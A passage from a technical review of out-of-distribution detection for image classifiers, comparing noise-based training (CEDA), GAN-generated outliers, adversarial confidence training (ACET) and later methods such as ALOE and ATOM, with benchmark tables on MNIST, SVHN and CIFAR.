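| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 80.0% | 32.7% | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classroom photographs | 73.8% | 73.5% | 87.2% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 61.4% | 1.0% | 67.2% | 100.0% |
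| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 57.0% | 29.0% | 71.0% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 56.0% | 54.7% | 71.8% | 71.1% |

The perfect scores on noise are the least informative, because the test noise came from the same generator as the training noise. They show that the network learned this kind of noise, but not how it would respond to other kinds.

Both digit classifiers became much less confident on photographs, although their CEDA training included no photographs from outside the task. The two photograph classifiers became less confident on house numbers, but their confidence on other photographs hardly changed. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the CIFAR-10 network accepted 78.3% of SVHN images without CEDA and 14.6% with it. For CIFAR-100 images, the shares were 71.5% and 72.0%.

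Hein and colleagues attribute the weak results to similar image structure, as between digits and letters or between two sets of photographs. The numbers fit this explanation, since house-number crops are often blurred, with large smooth areas, and so probably resemble filtered noise more than CIFAR-10 photographs do. Noise training seems to make the network confident only on images that share some of the local structure of its training images. For a network trained on photographs, any photograph has that structure, whatever it shows.

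### Do networks just memorize the noise?

Hendrycks and colleagues instead distorted images with noise and used the results as training outliers. They abandoned this method because the classifier "quickly memorized this statistical pattern" and detected new outliers no better than before. They also found that adding Gaussian noise to complex training images did not prepare a network for unfamiliar outliers.

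This objection to noise is serious, but it does not apply to CEDA in the same form. A noisy photograph still shows its original object, so only the added grain reliably marks it as an outlier. Once a network detects the grain, the penalty is so low that training on more such images hardly reduces it. CEDA's blurred noise contains neither an object nor fine grain. The lower confidence on SVHN also shows that the CEDA networks learned more than how to recognize the generator's output. Still, the unchanged confidence on CIFAR-100 is what one would expect from memorization.

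The failed recipe resembles a method that had worked elsewhere. In *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (2018), Hafner, Tran and colleagues added Gaussian noise to training inputs and trained the network to be uncertain on the noisy inputs. Their objective has the same form as in low-confidence training, except for the target. Their tasks were mainly regression, where the network predicts a number, so they replaced the uniform prediction with a wide normal distribution centred on the original label. The network thus kept its best guess for a noisy input and only widened the range around it.

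Hafner and colleagues tested the method on a problem with a single input variable, where training examples were available in only two bands. Training started with ten examples and added more where the expected information gain was highest. Over 20 runs, networks trained without the method overfitted the few examples they had, while networks trained with it made smaller errors outside the bands. The method also improved on published results for predicting flight delays from eight variables.

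The number of dimensions probably explains much of the difference between these tasks and images. With one input variable, noise can only move an example left or right, and either direction can lead into a gap in the data. With 3,072 variables, independent noise moves a photograph in a random direction, which almost always makes it look grainy rather than more like a different photograph.

For simple data, crude noise may be enough. In *Preliminary Investigation into Uncertainty-Aware Attack Stage Classification*, Gaudenzi, Nodari and colleagues (2025) classified the stage of a simulated cyberattack from binary features of a computer network. They considered generated outliers unsuitable for this task and instead flipped each input bit with a probability of 0.4. A probability of 0.5 would erase all information about the original input, so these outliers retain very little of it. Their classifier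 detected unfamiliar inputs well, but they tested it only in a small simulation.

### Outliers from a generator

If random noise is too easy to recognize, a second network can learn to produce harder outliers. Lee and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator G turns random numbers z into images and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. G learns to produce images that D rates as likely to be real, so its images gradually come to resemble the training data.

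Lee and colleagues did not want perfect imitations, because training the classifier to be unsure about those would work against the main task. They wanted images just outside the training data, on the theory that low confidence at this boundary would spread outwards. The generator therefore minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log(1-D(G(z))) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p(G(z)))\big],$$

where p is the classifier's prediction and β a weight. The first term is low when the discriminator takes the image for a real one. The second is low when the classifier's prediction is near uniform. An image that satisfies both is realistic but belongs to no class in particular. Training alternates between the discriminator, the generator and the classifier, which minimizes its usual loss plus the same KL term.

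In the reported results, at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, a classifier with ordinary training rejected 14.0% of a set of scene photographs, and one trained with the GAN method rejected 39.1%. A classifier trained with real SVHN images as outliers rejected only 10.5%, so generated outliers can work better than a badly chosen real dataset. For a classifier trained on SVHN, the GAN method raised the share of scene photographs rejected from 46.3% to 98.9%, but using ordinary CIFAR-10 images as training outliers raised it to 100.0%.

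To get these figures, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each outlier dataset to choose β, the batch size and the learning rate for that dataset, and they reported the best test result. Someone who doesn't know the future outliers cannot do this. When Hendrycks and colleagues reran the published code with its default settings and tested a single network on all outliers, most of the GAN's advantage disappeared. On CIFAR-10, the GAN raised AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, but FPR95 (with outliers as positives) worsened from 32.3% to 37.3%. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 67.2% to 69.3% and FPR95 barely changed. They did not try larger images or text, which the GANs of the time could not generate reliably.

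The objective is also a problem because it trains the generator to produce images to which the classifier already assigns low confidence, and the penalty has almost no gradient on such images.

Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, reversed the generator's goal. Their generator maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log(1-D(G(z))) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p(G(z))\,\|\,U)\big].$$

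The generator produces images that the discriminator labels as fake but the classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. Low-confidence training is supposed to remove these mistakes. ACET has the same aim, but instead of using a generator, it searches near each noise image with gradient steps.

The generator's KL divergence swaps the order of the two distributions, which caps its reward for confidence at log K. The classifier keeps the original order because that gives stronger gradients.

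On handwritten letters and digits, the generator of Lee and colleagues produced what looked like complete characters, which are legitimate inputs that the classifier should be confident about. The reversed generator produced fragments of characters. With clothing images as test outliers, the reversed method performed nearly as well as training the classifier on clothing images directly. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC over three outlier datasets was about 12% better on average than with the original GAN. These results come from a short paper by Sricharan and Srivastava with few experiments, so they are better evidence that the reversed method helps than of how much it helps.

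### Covering the boundary on purpose

A generator can also miss most of the boundary, because its objective doesn't require varied images. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, tested the GAN of Lee and colleagues on simple three-dimensional data. Even after much tuning, its samples covered only part of the boundary. The original demonstration had looked better, but it used a classifier already trained on outliers near the boundary, which helped the generator find them.

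Their alternative starts from a conditional variational autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. One compresses an image to a few numbers, called its latent code, and the other reconstructs the image from that code and the class label. For MNIST the code has eight numbers, so the possible reconstructions form an eight-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of images. This surface approximates the set of plausible digits.

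An image can lie outside the training data either off this surface or on it but beyond the known examples. Vernekar and colleagues generated both kinds of outlier. To make outliers off the surface, they computed the 776 directions perpendicular to it at a training image and moved the image a distance between 0.1 and 1.0 along a random combination of them. To make outliers on the surface, they fitted a normal distribution to the latent codes of each class, found the ellipsoid that contains 95% of them, and decoded random points on its edge. They then trained the classifier to put all these images in a reject class.

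The off-surface outliers may differ little from ordinary random noise. A random direction in 784 dimensions has, on average, 99% of its squared length in the 776 off-surface directions. If the method samples those directions evenly, the result is close to adding faint random noise, which Hendrycks and colleagues found unhelpful as a source of outliers for complex images. The on-surface outliers differ more from noise because they change the shape of the digit.

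The table gives AUROC for three of the tests.

| Trained on | Test outliers | Ordinary training | GAN of Lee and colleagues | Autoencoder outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 93.6% | 93.0% | 99.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 70.6% | 67.0% | 98.7% |
| MNIST digits 0–4 | MNIST digits 5–9 | 94.2% | 92.9% | 93.8% |

The first two gains are large. For each classifier, Vernekar and colleagues chose their settings on one set of letter images and kept them fixed across test outliers, though they reported the better of two detection scores. In the third test, where the outliers came from the same source as the training data and differed only in class, the method did no better than ordinary training. All of these images are small and grey. The method depends on an autoencoder that captures the training data well, which is much harder for varied colour photographs, and they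 left CIFAR-10 to future work.

### Noise before the real training begins

CEDA uses noise throughout training. In the more recent *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, Cheon and Paik (2024) used it only at the start. They first trained a network on Gaussian noise with random labels, drawing new noise and labels at every step. Because the labels are random, the target is uniform on average. They then trained the network on real images as usual, without noise or an extra penalty.

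The idea comes from the brain, where spontaneous activity shapes neural connections before birth. It also addresses a problem Cheon and Paik found in networks with standard random starting weights, which were overconfident before any training and arbitrarily favoured some classes. After the noise phase, confidence was near chance on noise and on CIFAR-10 and SVHN images the network had never seen.

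They tested ReLU networks of two to six layers on 500 to 32,000 CIFAR-10 images. The main measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions grouped by confidence. Noise pretraining lowered this error at every depth and training set size, most clearly for deep networks with little data, where overconfidence is usually worst. Networks pretrained on noise and then trained on CIFAR-10 were also less confident on SVHN, and their AUROC was significantly higher over ten networks.

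Training on noise first may affect predictions on photographs because the easiest way to make predictions uniform on noise is to shrink the last layer's weights, which brings every logit closer to zero for every input. The network would then begin training on real data from a neutral state instead of having to unlearn arbitrary preferences. If so, the benefit comes from a better starting point and has little to do with recognizing outliers. Long training on real data could also gradually erase this benefit, because nothing in the later loss preserves it, whereas CEDA's penalty remains active until the last step.

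Cheon and Paik also call random initialization the underlying cause of miscalibration. Their experiments show that it contributes in small networks with limited data, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the theorem about ReLU networks holds for any starting weights. They compared their method with ordinary initialization, so it is unclear how it would compare with showing noise throughout training. They acknowledge that they did not test large models or standard benchmarks. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026, according to the press release *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”* (2026) from KAIST, the Korean university where they work.

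Noise can also be used after the classifier is trained. In *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum*, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026) leave the original network unchanged and use noise to train a separate model that estimates the network's uncertainty. They report better results than earlier methods on a range of benchmarks. This approach can't reduce the classifier's accuracy, but its probabilities remain as overconfident as before, so users must also consult the second model.

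## What does optimizing the noise against the classifier add?

CEDA penalizes confidence only at the noise images it draws. Its networks have low confidence on new noise from the same generator, but a search that starts at such an image and changes each pixel value by up to 0.3 can usually find an input on which the network's confidence is almost 100%. Hein and colleagues therefore proposed a second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), which runs this search during training and penalizes confidence on the inputs it finds.

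### A maximization inside a minimization

ACET changes only the noise term of CEDA's objective. With θ standing for the network's weights, it becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\lVert u-z\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\max_k\,\log p_k(u)\Big].$$

Here u ranges over the ε-ball around the noise image z, and the L-infinity distance $\lVert u-z\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. The inner maximization searches for the point in the ball where the network is most confident, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the confidence there. If the highest confidence in a ball is low, confidence is low everywhere in it. When ε = 0, the objective is the same as CEDA's.

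ACET's objective takes its form from adversarial training, in which an inner search alters labelled images to raise the classification loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, showed that one can train on such an objective by updating the weights as if the highest-loss point found were an ordinary training example. This relies on Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the loss at the maximizing point, so there is no need to differentiate through the search. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply, because the search only approximates the maximum. In practice the approximation seems good enough near real images. When Mądry and colleagues started 100,000 searches from random points around each of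 several test images, the final losses clustered tightly. ACET's searches start near noise, where the approximation may not be good enough.

As an algorithm, one training step of ACET looks like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and generate an equal number of noise images with CEDA's recipe.
2. From each noise image, run 40 PGD steps that raise the maximal log confidence within the ball of radius 0.3. Each step moves every pixel value by 0.0075 in the direction of the gradient's sign.
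3. Add the usual loss on the labelled images to the penalty on the altered noise, and update the weights once.

Forty steps of 0.0075 add up to 0.3, the radius of the ball, so a pixel value that starts at the centre reaches the edge only if every step goes in the same direction. The search must be rerun for each batch because the weights have changed, and its forty extra gradient computations per noise image account for most of the added training time.

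Each search step uses only the sign of the gradient, so the search keeps moving even where the softmax is nearly saturated. The weight update, however, depends on the gradient's size, and the maximal log confidence penalty has almost no gradient on the very confident inputs that the search finds. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, found this penalty harder to optimize and replaced it with cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. Their ACET training was still fragile. The search seemed to stop working partway through training with a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 and with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100.

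### Why confidence survives next to the noise

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced the problem to the number of input dimensions. Small changes across many dimensions can add up to a large change in a logit.

Take two classes whose logit gap is a linear function of a 3,072-value image, and suppose that every weight in it is either 0.01 or −0.01. At some noise image z the gap is zero, so confidence is 50%, which is all that CEDA asks for. Now move every pixel value by 0.3, up or down at random. Most of the effects cancel, the gap typically shifts by $0.3 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.17$, and confidence rises to 54%. If each move instead matches the sign of its weight, nothing cancels. The gap shifts by $0.3 \times 0.01 \times 3072 \approx 9.2$, and confidence rises to 99.99%. Both images are equally far from z, but a random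 change achieves even a tenth of the second effect less than once in ten million tries. (A ReLU network is linear only in pieces, which is why PGD recomputes the gradient after each step.)

Drawing more noise is therefore a poor way to find these directions. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) says ACET searches for them because random sampling is statistically inefficient. Goodfellow and colleagues had found something similar for ordinary adversarial images. Their MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of adversarially altered digits. Adding random noise of the same maximum size to the training images left that error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, while training on adversarial digits cut it to 17.9%.

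They also encountered CEDA's weakness four years before CEDA was introduced. They trained a network until it no longer gave any class more than 50% confidence on Gaussian noise, but a single gradient-sign step from the noise still fooled it.

CEDA probably has a further weakness because it blurs its training noise, which removes nearly all the fine pixel-level variation. The adversarial search changes each pixel separately and can restore that variation, producing images unlike any that the penalty was applied to in training.

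### Why the optimized images still look like noise

A radius of 0.3 is large enough to turn a medium-grey noise image into a plainly visible digit, by lightening the pixels along the digit's strokes by 0.3 and darkening the rest by 0.3. But the optimized images that Hein and colleagues show for MNIST and CIFAR-10 have no structure resembling the training images.

The reason therefore lies in the classifier, not the size of the ball. The search follows whatever raises confidence fastest, which in an ordinary network is a fine pattern spread over all the pixels. This happens even in very simple models, such as a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The most damaging change for that classifier can be calculated exactly, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that it looks unrelated to either digit to a person.

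ACET's uniform target is correct only if the altered image still belongs to no class. If the search drew digits, training on them would teach the network to be unsure about digits. Hein and colleagues argue that with generic noise this is too rare to do harm. But the risk may grow as training succeeds, because once fine patterns stop raising confidence, the main way left to raise it is to add real features. Augustin and colleagues saw such a change in ACET networks trained with real photographs as outliers. When they optimized test images towards a chosen class, some features of that class appeared, whereas an ordinary network became very confident when only high-frequency noise was added.

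### The test with 200 search steps

For the test, Hein and colleagues kept the radius and step size but ran 200 steps instead of 40. The table gives the mean confidence on the resulting adversarial noise.

| Trained on | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| SVHN | 100.0% | 94.6% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

On the two colour datasets, CEDA is barely better than ordinary training once a search has optimized the noise against the classifier, although both CEDA networks had the minimum 10% confidence on the same kind of noise before the search. ACET's confidence stays almost as low after the search. The longer search raises it only slightly, so the network has learned to withstand more than the first 40 steps.

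In a 2019 interview with CVPR Daily, a conference newspaper, Hein said that a search near the noise is "always successful" against networks trained on noise alone. MNIST is an exception, where CEDA did better than ACET. That result depends on the noise used, so it doesn't show that plain noise is enough for simple images. An earlier version of the paper used noise with less blur and a different contrast adjustment. In that version, a search of only 40 steps with the same radius on MNIST raised CEDA's mean confidence to 81.1%, compared with 10.4% for ACET.

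A low number can also result from a search that got stuck. Where a network's prediction is uniform and flat, the gradient gives no useful direction, even if confident inputs exist elsewhere in the ball. On CIFAR-100, Hein and colleagues noticed that each search either reached 100% confidence or gained nothing. The searches mostly succeeded against CEDA and rarely against ACET. Mądry and colleagues instead found tightly clustered results around real images, so a failed search is weaker evidence here that the ball contains no confident inputs.

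If the same all-or-nothing pattern held for the means in the table, with every search ending at either 10% or 100%, ACET's 11.2% on CIFAR-10 would mean that about 1.3% of the noise images had a neighbour on which the network was certain. The share would be about 7% for the 16.2% on MNIST. A user who cares about the average case can ignore these images, but ACET's objective targets the worst case.

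### An unplanned effect on adversarial test images

ACET never alters labelled images during training, but Hein and colleagues also tested it on adversarial test images, which a search had altered to make the network misclassify them. On CIFAR-10, confidence separated these from the unaltered test images with an AUROC of 3.4% after ordinary training and 51.2% after ACET.

This is a large change: the classifier is no longer consistently more confident on adversarial photographs than on real ones. But its confidence still separates the two only about as well as chance. On MNIST, ACET's mean confidence on adversarial digits was 85.4%, which most confidence thresholds would accept.

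The size of the effect also varies a great deal with the settings. The earlier version of the paper reported these AUROCs on adversarial test images:

| Trained on | Ordinary training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 42.1% | 96.1% |
| SVHN | 5.2% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6% | 2.1% |

In that version, ACET made adversarial digits easy to detect but did not help on CIFAR-10. Hein and colleagues then changed the noise, doubled the number of search steps in training from 20 to 40, and raised the radius for colour images from 0.1 to 0.3. Because they made these changes together, it is impossible to tell which one shifted the benefit from digits to photographs.

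They called the effect "to some extent unexpected", since ACET trains for low confidence far from the data and adversarial images are close to it. They explained it by arguing that adversarial images lie off the data manifold, the thin surface in the space of all images that contains the realistic ones, and are in that sense out-of-distribution too. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), which Hein co-wrote, found that ordinary adversarial examples do leave the manifold. But a network won't necessarily treat them like noise, because an altered photograph can be off the manifold and still be much closer to the original photograph than to any noise image used in ACET training.

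Augustin and colleagues offer a different explanation, which seems more convincing. In their view, training on optimized outliers trains the network not to change its confidence in response to spurious patterns, and this carries over to in-distribution images. The explanation does not require adversarial photographs to resemble noise.

Their experiments support this, although they used real photographs as training outliers. When an attacker could change each CIFAR-10 test image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5, the network still classified 0.0% of images correctly with ordinary training, 0.0% with outlier exposure and 52.3% with ACET. Outlier exposure used the same photographs without the search, so the photographs alone cannot explain the gain. The comparison is imperfect because the ACET network was also smaller, with 18 layers instead of 50. Training directly on adversarial versions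 of labelled images gave 65% to 70%. ACET's results varied widely between datasets, reaching only 28.8% on SVHN and 6.2% on a set of larger photographs with a correspondingly larger radius.

### How much of the image space do the balls cover?

ACET asks for low confidence in a whole region around each noise image, which sounds like a way to fill the space between the training images. In high dimensions, the region is vanishingly small. A ball of radius 0.3 allows each pixel value to vary over at most 0.6 of its range. For a CIFAR-10 image, the share of the cube inside one ball is therefore at most

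$$0.6^{3072} \approx 3 \times 10^{-682}.$$

The ball around one noise image fills less than $10^{-681}$ of the cube. Training for 100 epochs on 50,000 labelled images, with one noise image for each, produces five million balls. Even if none of them overlapped, together they would fill less than $10^{-674}$ of the cube. MNIST images have only 784 values, but a single ball covers less than $10^{-173}$ of their space.

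A new noise image will almost never fall inside a ball used in training either. The probability that two images of unblurred uniform noise agree to within 0.3 at every pixel value is about $10^{-898}$. Blurring correlates neighbouring values, which raises this probability enormously, but it should still be small. ACET's low confidence on adversarial noise in the test is therefore already generalization, since the network never trained on those regions.

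Any effect on real images must also come from generalization, and there is some effect. On greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, the ordinary MNIST network's confidence went as high as 99.60%, while the ACET network's peaked at 40.41%. For the SVHN networks, however, Hein and colleagues found that CEDA and ACET detected photographs about equally well, and that ACET was clearly better only on adversarial noise and adversarial test images. The protection also doesn't automatically extend to other regions around noise. Meinke and Hein later trained ACET on uniform noise with the same radius, then attacked it within large balls of a different shape that barely overlap with the training balls. Their attack succeeded on 64.5% of the noise images for CIFAR-10 and on more than 95% for SVHN and CIFAR-100.

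## How well does low confidence hold under attack around outliers?

Low confidence around an outlier can mean that the network is unsure at the sampled points, that an attack found no confident input nearby, or that a proof rules out such an input. On colour images, the original tests supported only the first claim for CEDA and the second for ACET.

To measure the worst case, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, use a stricter form of AUROC. Each outlier z moves to the most confident point in its own ε-ball B(z, ε) before the comparison with a random in-distribution input x:

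$$\text{worst-case AUROC} = P\Big(\mathrm{Conf}(x) > \max_{u \in B(z,\epsilon)} \mathrm{Conf}(u)\Big)$$

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a network of realistic size, but attacks and certified bounds give a range for the worst-case AUROC. An attack may miss the most confident point, so the AUROC under attack is an upper limit. The lower limit is the guaranteed AUROC, which is computed from a certified bound on confidence that may be higher than the true maximum. ACET and outlier exposure provide no certified bound, so their guaranteed AUROC is 0% even if every attack fails.

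### Attacking uniform noise in large balls

Meinke and Hein attacked networks around 200 images of uniform noise. For each image, they ran 500 steps of PGD from each of 50 random starting points, for a total of 25,000 steps per image, compared with 200 in the original test of ACET. They counted an attack as successful if the network's confidence exceeded its median confidence on in-distribution images.

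They measured distance as

$$d(x,y) = \lVert C^{-1/2}(x-y)\rVert_2,$$

where C is the covariance matrix of the training images, adjusted so that no direction has a variance close to zero. A ball under this distance is an ellipsoid. It extends far in directions in which the training images vary a lot, which for photographs are mostly smooth changes of light and dark. In directions in which they hardly vary, such as fine grain, it is thin. The adjustment still allows the longest axis to be 1,000 times the shortest.

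Meinke and Hein set the size of each ellipsoid using their own method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), which combines a classifier with simple density models of the in-distribution data and the outliers. They used the largest ellipsoid in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1 times the uniform value, a limit of 11% for ten classes and 1.1% for a hundred. CCU therefore could not fail this test. The results are still informative about the other methods, and none of the ellipsoids contained a training or test image.

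The table compares outlier exposure with two versions of ACET. Outlier exposure and the first version of ACET used training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. The second version started its searches from uniform noise.

| Trained on | Outlier exposure: attack success | AUROC | ACET from photographs: attack success | AUROC | ACET from noise: attack success | AUROC |
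|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 35.2% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 35.7% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| SVHN | 100% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 96.5% | 95.5% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.0% | 0% | 99.9% | 64.5% | 35.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 95.8% | 96.5% | 14.6% |

Outlier exposure separated unmodified uniform noise from in-distribution images with an AUROC of at least 97.6% on all five datasets, but an adversarial attack that searched around the noise succeeded on every noise image.

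ACET trained from photographs failed on at most 7 of the 200 images. This is a strong result, but it does not prove that confident inputs are absent. Even if all 200 attacks had failed, the true success rate could still be about 1.5%. Results on one dataset are also a poor guide to results on another. For example, the GAN method of Lee and colleagues resisted every attack on SVHN and none on CIFAR-10.

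### Why training on noise did not protect the noise

According to Meinke and Hein, the noise version fails because it was trained on balls, while the attack searches ellipsoids. For example, a smooth pattern that darkens one half of the image by 0.5 and lightens the other half by 0.5 lies outside a training ball of radius 0.3 but points along the long axes of the ellipsoid.

This mismatch explains why the noise version failed, but perhaps not why the version that started from photographs succeeded. The search from photographs also took 40 gradient-sign steps, which suggests that it used L-infinity balls too. If so, both versions had the mismatch, and the photographs account for the different results. Photographs contain the smooth, large-scale patterns that the ellipsoids allow and that uniform noise lacks, so the penalty had already acted on such patterns during training.

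### The price in ordinary detection

Resistance to attack did not make ACET a better detector of unaltered outliers. Meinke and Hein measured these AUROCs without any attack, with ACET trained from photographs:

| Trained on | Test outliers | Ordinary training | ACET | Outlier exposure | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 89.2% | 95.0% | 95.8% | 92.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
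| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.8% | 93.7% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classroom photographs | 91.9% | 91.2% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.6% | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 78.8% | 73.9% | 93.5% | 94.2% |

On the three colour datasets, ACET was slightly worse than a network trained without outliers. ACET used the same collection of photographs as outlier exposure, so its adversarial search seems to have cancelled the benefit of training on them, possibly because requiring low confidence throughout a large ball around a photograph conflicts with being confident on similar photographs from the task.

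Later experiments fit this explanation. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained ACET for CIFAR-10 with a radius of only 0.01 and replaced the penalty on maximal log confidence with cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which worked better. With CIFAR-100 images as outliers, its AUROC was 90.7%, compared with 84.3% for ordinary training and 92.4% for outlier exposure. Most of the earlier drop in detection performance had disappeared, but the smaller radius also meant a much smaller protected region.

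### Attacks that start from real images

Bitterwolf and colleagues then attacked these networks around real images. In one example, a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure had low confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of its classes. An attack that changed each pixel value by at most 0.01, which is hardly visible, made the network overconfident. The table gives AUROCs before and after such attacks. The largest allowed change to a pixel value was 0.01 for CIFAR-10, 0.03 for SVHN and 0.3 for MNIST, the same as in ACET's training.

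| Trained on | Test outliers | Outlier exposure, unaltered | Outlier exposure, attacked | ACET, unaltered | ACET, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 92.4% | 11.0% | 90.7% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 97.6% | 3.7% | 96.6% | 88.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 100.0% | 60.2% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 99.9% | 76.8% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 92.7% | 50.9% | 95.9% | 61.5% |

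ACET's advantage is large everywhere except on letters, where some outliers look like digits and nobody should expect a perfect score.

These figures depend on the strength of the attack, because PGD stalls wherever the network's output is flat. This is unlikely around labelled images if the network classifies well, but around an outlier every unit in some layer may be off, which makes the output flat. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that large random starting steps often put their MNIST attacks in these regions. They therefore also started attacks close to the original image, raised its contrast first, and reused the most confident images found against other networks. Without those reused images, the CEDA network in particular would have looked far more robust than it was.

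### ALOE, ATOM and RATIO

The attacks so far try to make a detector accept an outlier. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) adds the opposite attack, which makes the detector reject a legitimate input. In the paper's example, the first kind of attack makes a slightly altered mailbox pass as a stop sign, and the second makes the detector reject an altered stop sign, so the car doesn't react to it. Existing detectors were very weak against such changes. Ten search steps that shifted each pixel value by at most 1/255 in total (one brightness level) raised the false positive rate of outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 by 95.5 percentage points.

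Their method, ALOE (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure), runs a search on both halves of each batch:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z+\delta)\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training, and the second is close to ACET with real images as outliers. Chen and colleagues report that ALOE raised AUROC under attack by 58.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 46.6 on CIFAR-100. Attacking only the labelled images during training worked less well, even when the network also saw unaltered outliers.

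Researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept slightly altered in-distribution images. Chen and colleagues argue that it should, because a slightly altered stop sign is still a stop sign. Meinke and colleagues agree when the changes resemble camera noise, but reply that other changes are so untypical that rejection is reasonable. They also avoid adversarial training on labelled images because it lowers accuracy. The choice depends on whether a false rejection is dangerous or merely sends the image to a person.

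*ATOM* (2020), by the same five researchers as ALOE, changes which outliers the network trains on, selecting ones that are harder to tell from the training data. Most images in a large collection are easy to tell from that data, so training on them leaves the detector's boundary loose. Before each epoch, the current network scores a random sample of N outliers and sorts them from hardest to easiest. Training then uses n of them, starting at position q, so a larger q gives easier outliers. PGD alters half of the chosen images, and the network learns to put all n in a reject class. The aim is a boundary with enough margin that a small change cannot move an outlier across it.

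Augustin and colleagues combined ACET with adversarial training on labelled images and called the result RATIO. It resembles ALOE but measures perturbations by Euclidean distance. They report that adding perturbed outliers to the training can improve accuracy on perturbed in-distribution images. Ordinary adversarial training tends to overfit, so its robustness peaks before training ends, but RATIO's was highest at the end. They attribute this to the extra images, since both parts of the loss train the network to keep its prediction constant within a ball around each image.

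### A stronger attack on the same networks

ATOM's published results were impressive. According to the survey by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a PGD attack of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10 left ATOM with an FPR95 of 20.6%, compared with 74.5% for ACET. (In-distribution images are the positive group here.)

Meinke and colleagues then tested the same networks with a better attack. They combined several forms of PGD with a random search that needs no gradients, and varied the starting points, for instance by lowering the contrast of the image or adding a tiny amount of noise. The next table compares CIFAR-10 networks, with CIFAR-100 images as outliers and a radius of 0.01. The ATOM developers had trained their networks for a radius about three times as large, so those networks should have withstood this attack easily. The first row repeats the ACET result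 of Bitterwolf and colleagues, who used their own attack.

| Network | Training outliers | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACET, 2020 network | Tiny Images | 90.7% | 74.5% |
| ACET, from the ATOM developers | Tiny Images | 91.2% | 80.5% |
| ACET, retrained in 2021 | OpenImages | 86.0% | 4.0% |
| ATOM, from its developers | Tiny Images | 93.7% | 14.4% |
| ATOM, retrained in 2021 | OpenImages | 78.3% | 21.7% |
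| Outlier exposure, 2021 network | OpenImages | 91.1% | 0.9% |

Most of ATOM's apparent robustness came from testing it with a weak attack. On CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, the developers' ATOM and ACET networks both fell to 0.2%. The 2024 survey's summary table still lists ATOM's original figures, which look better than those of most later methods.

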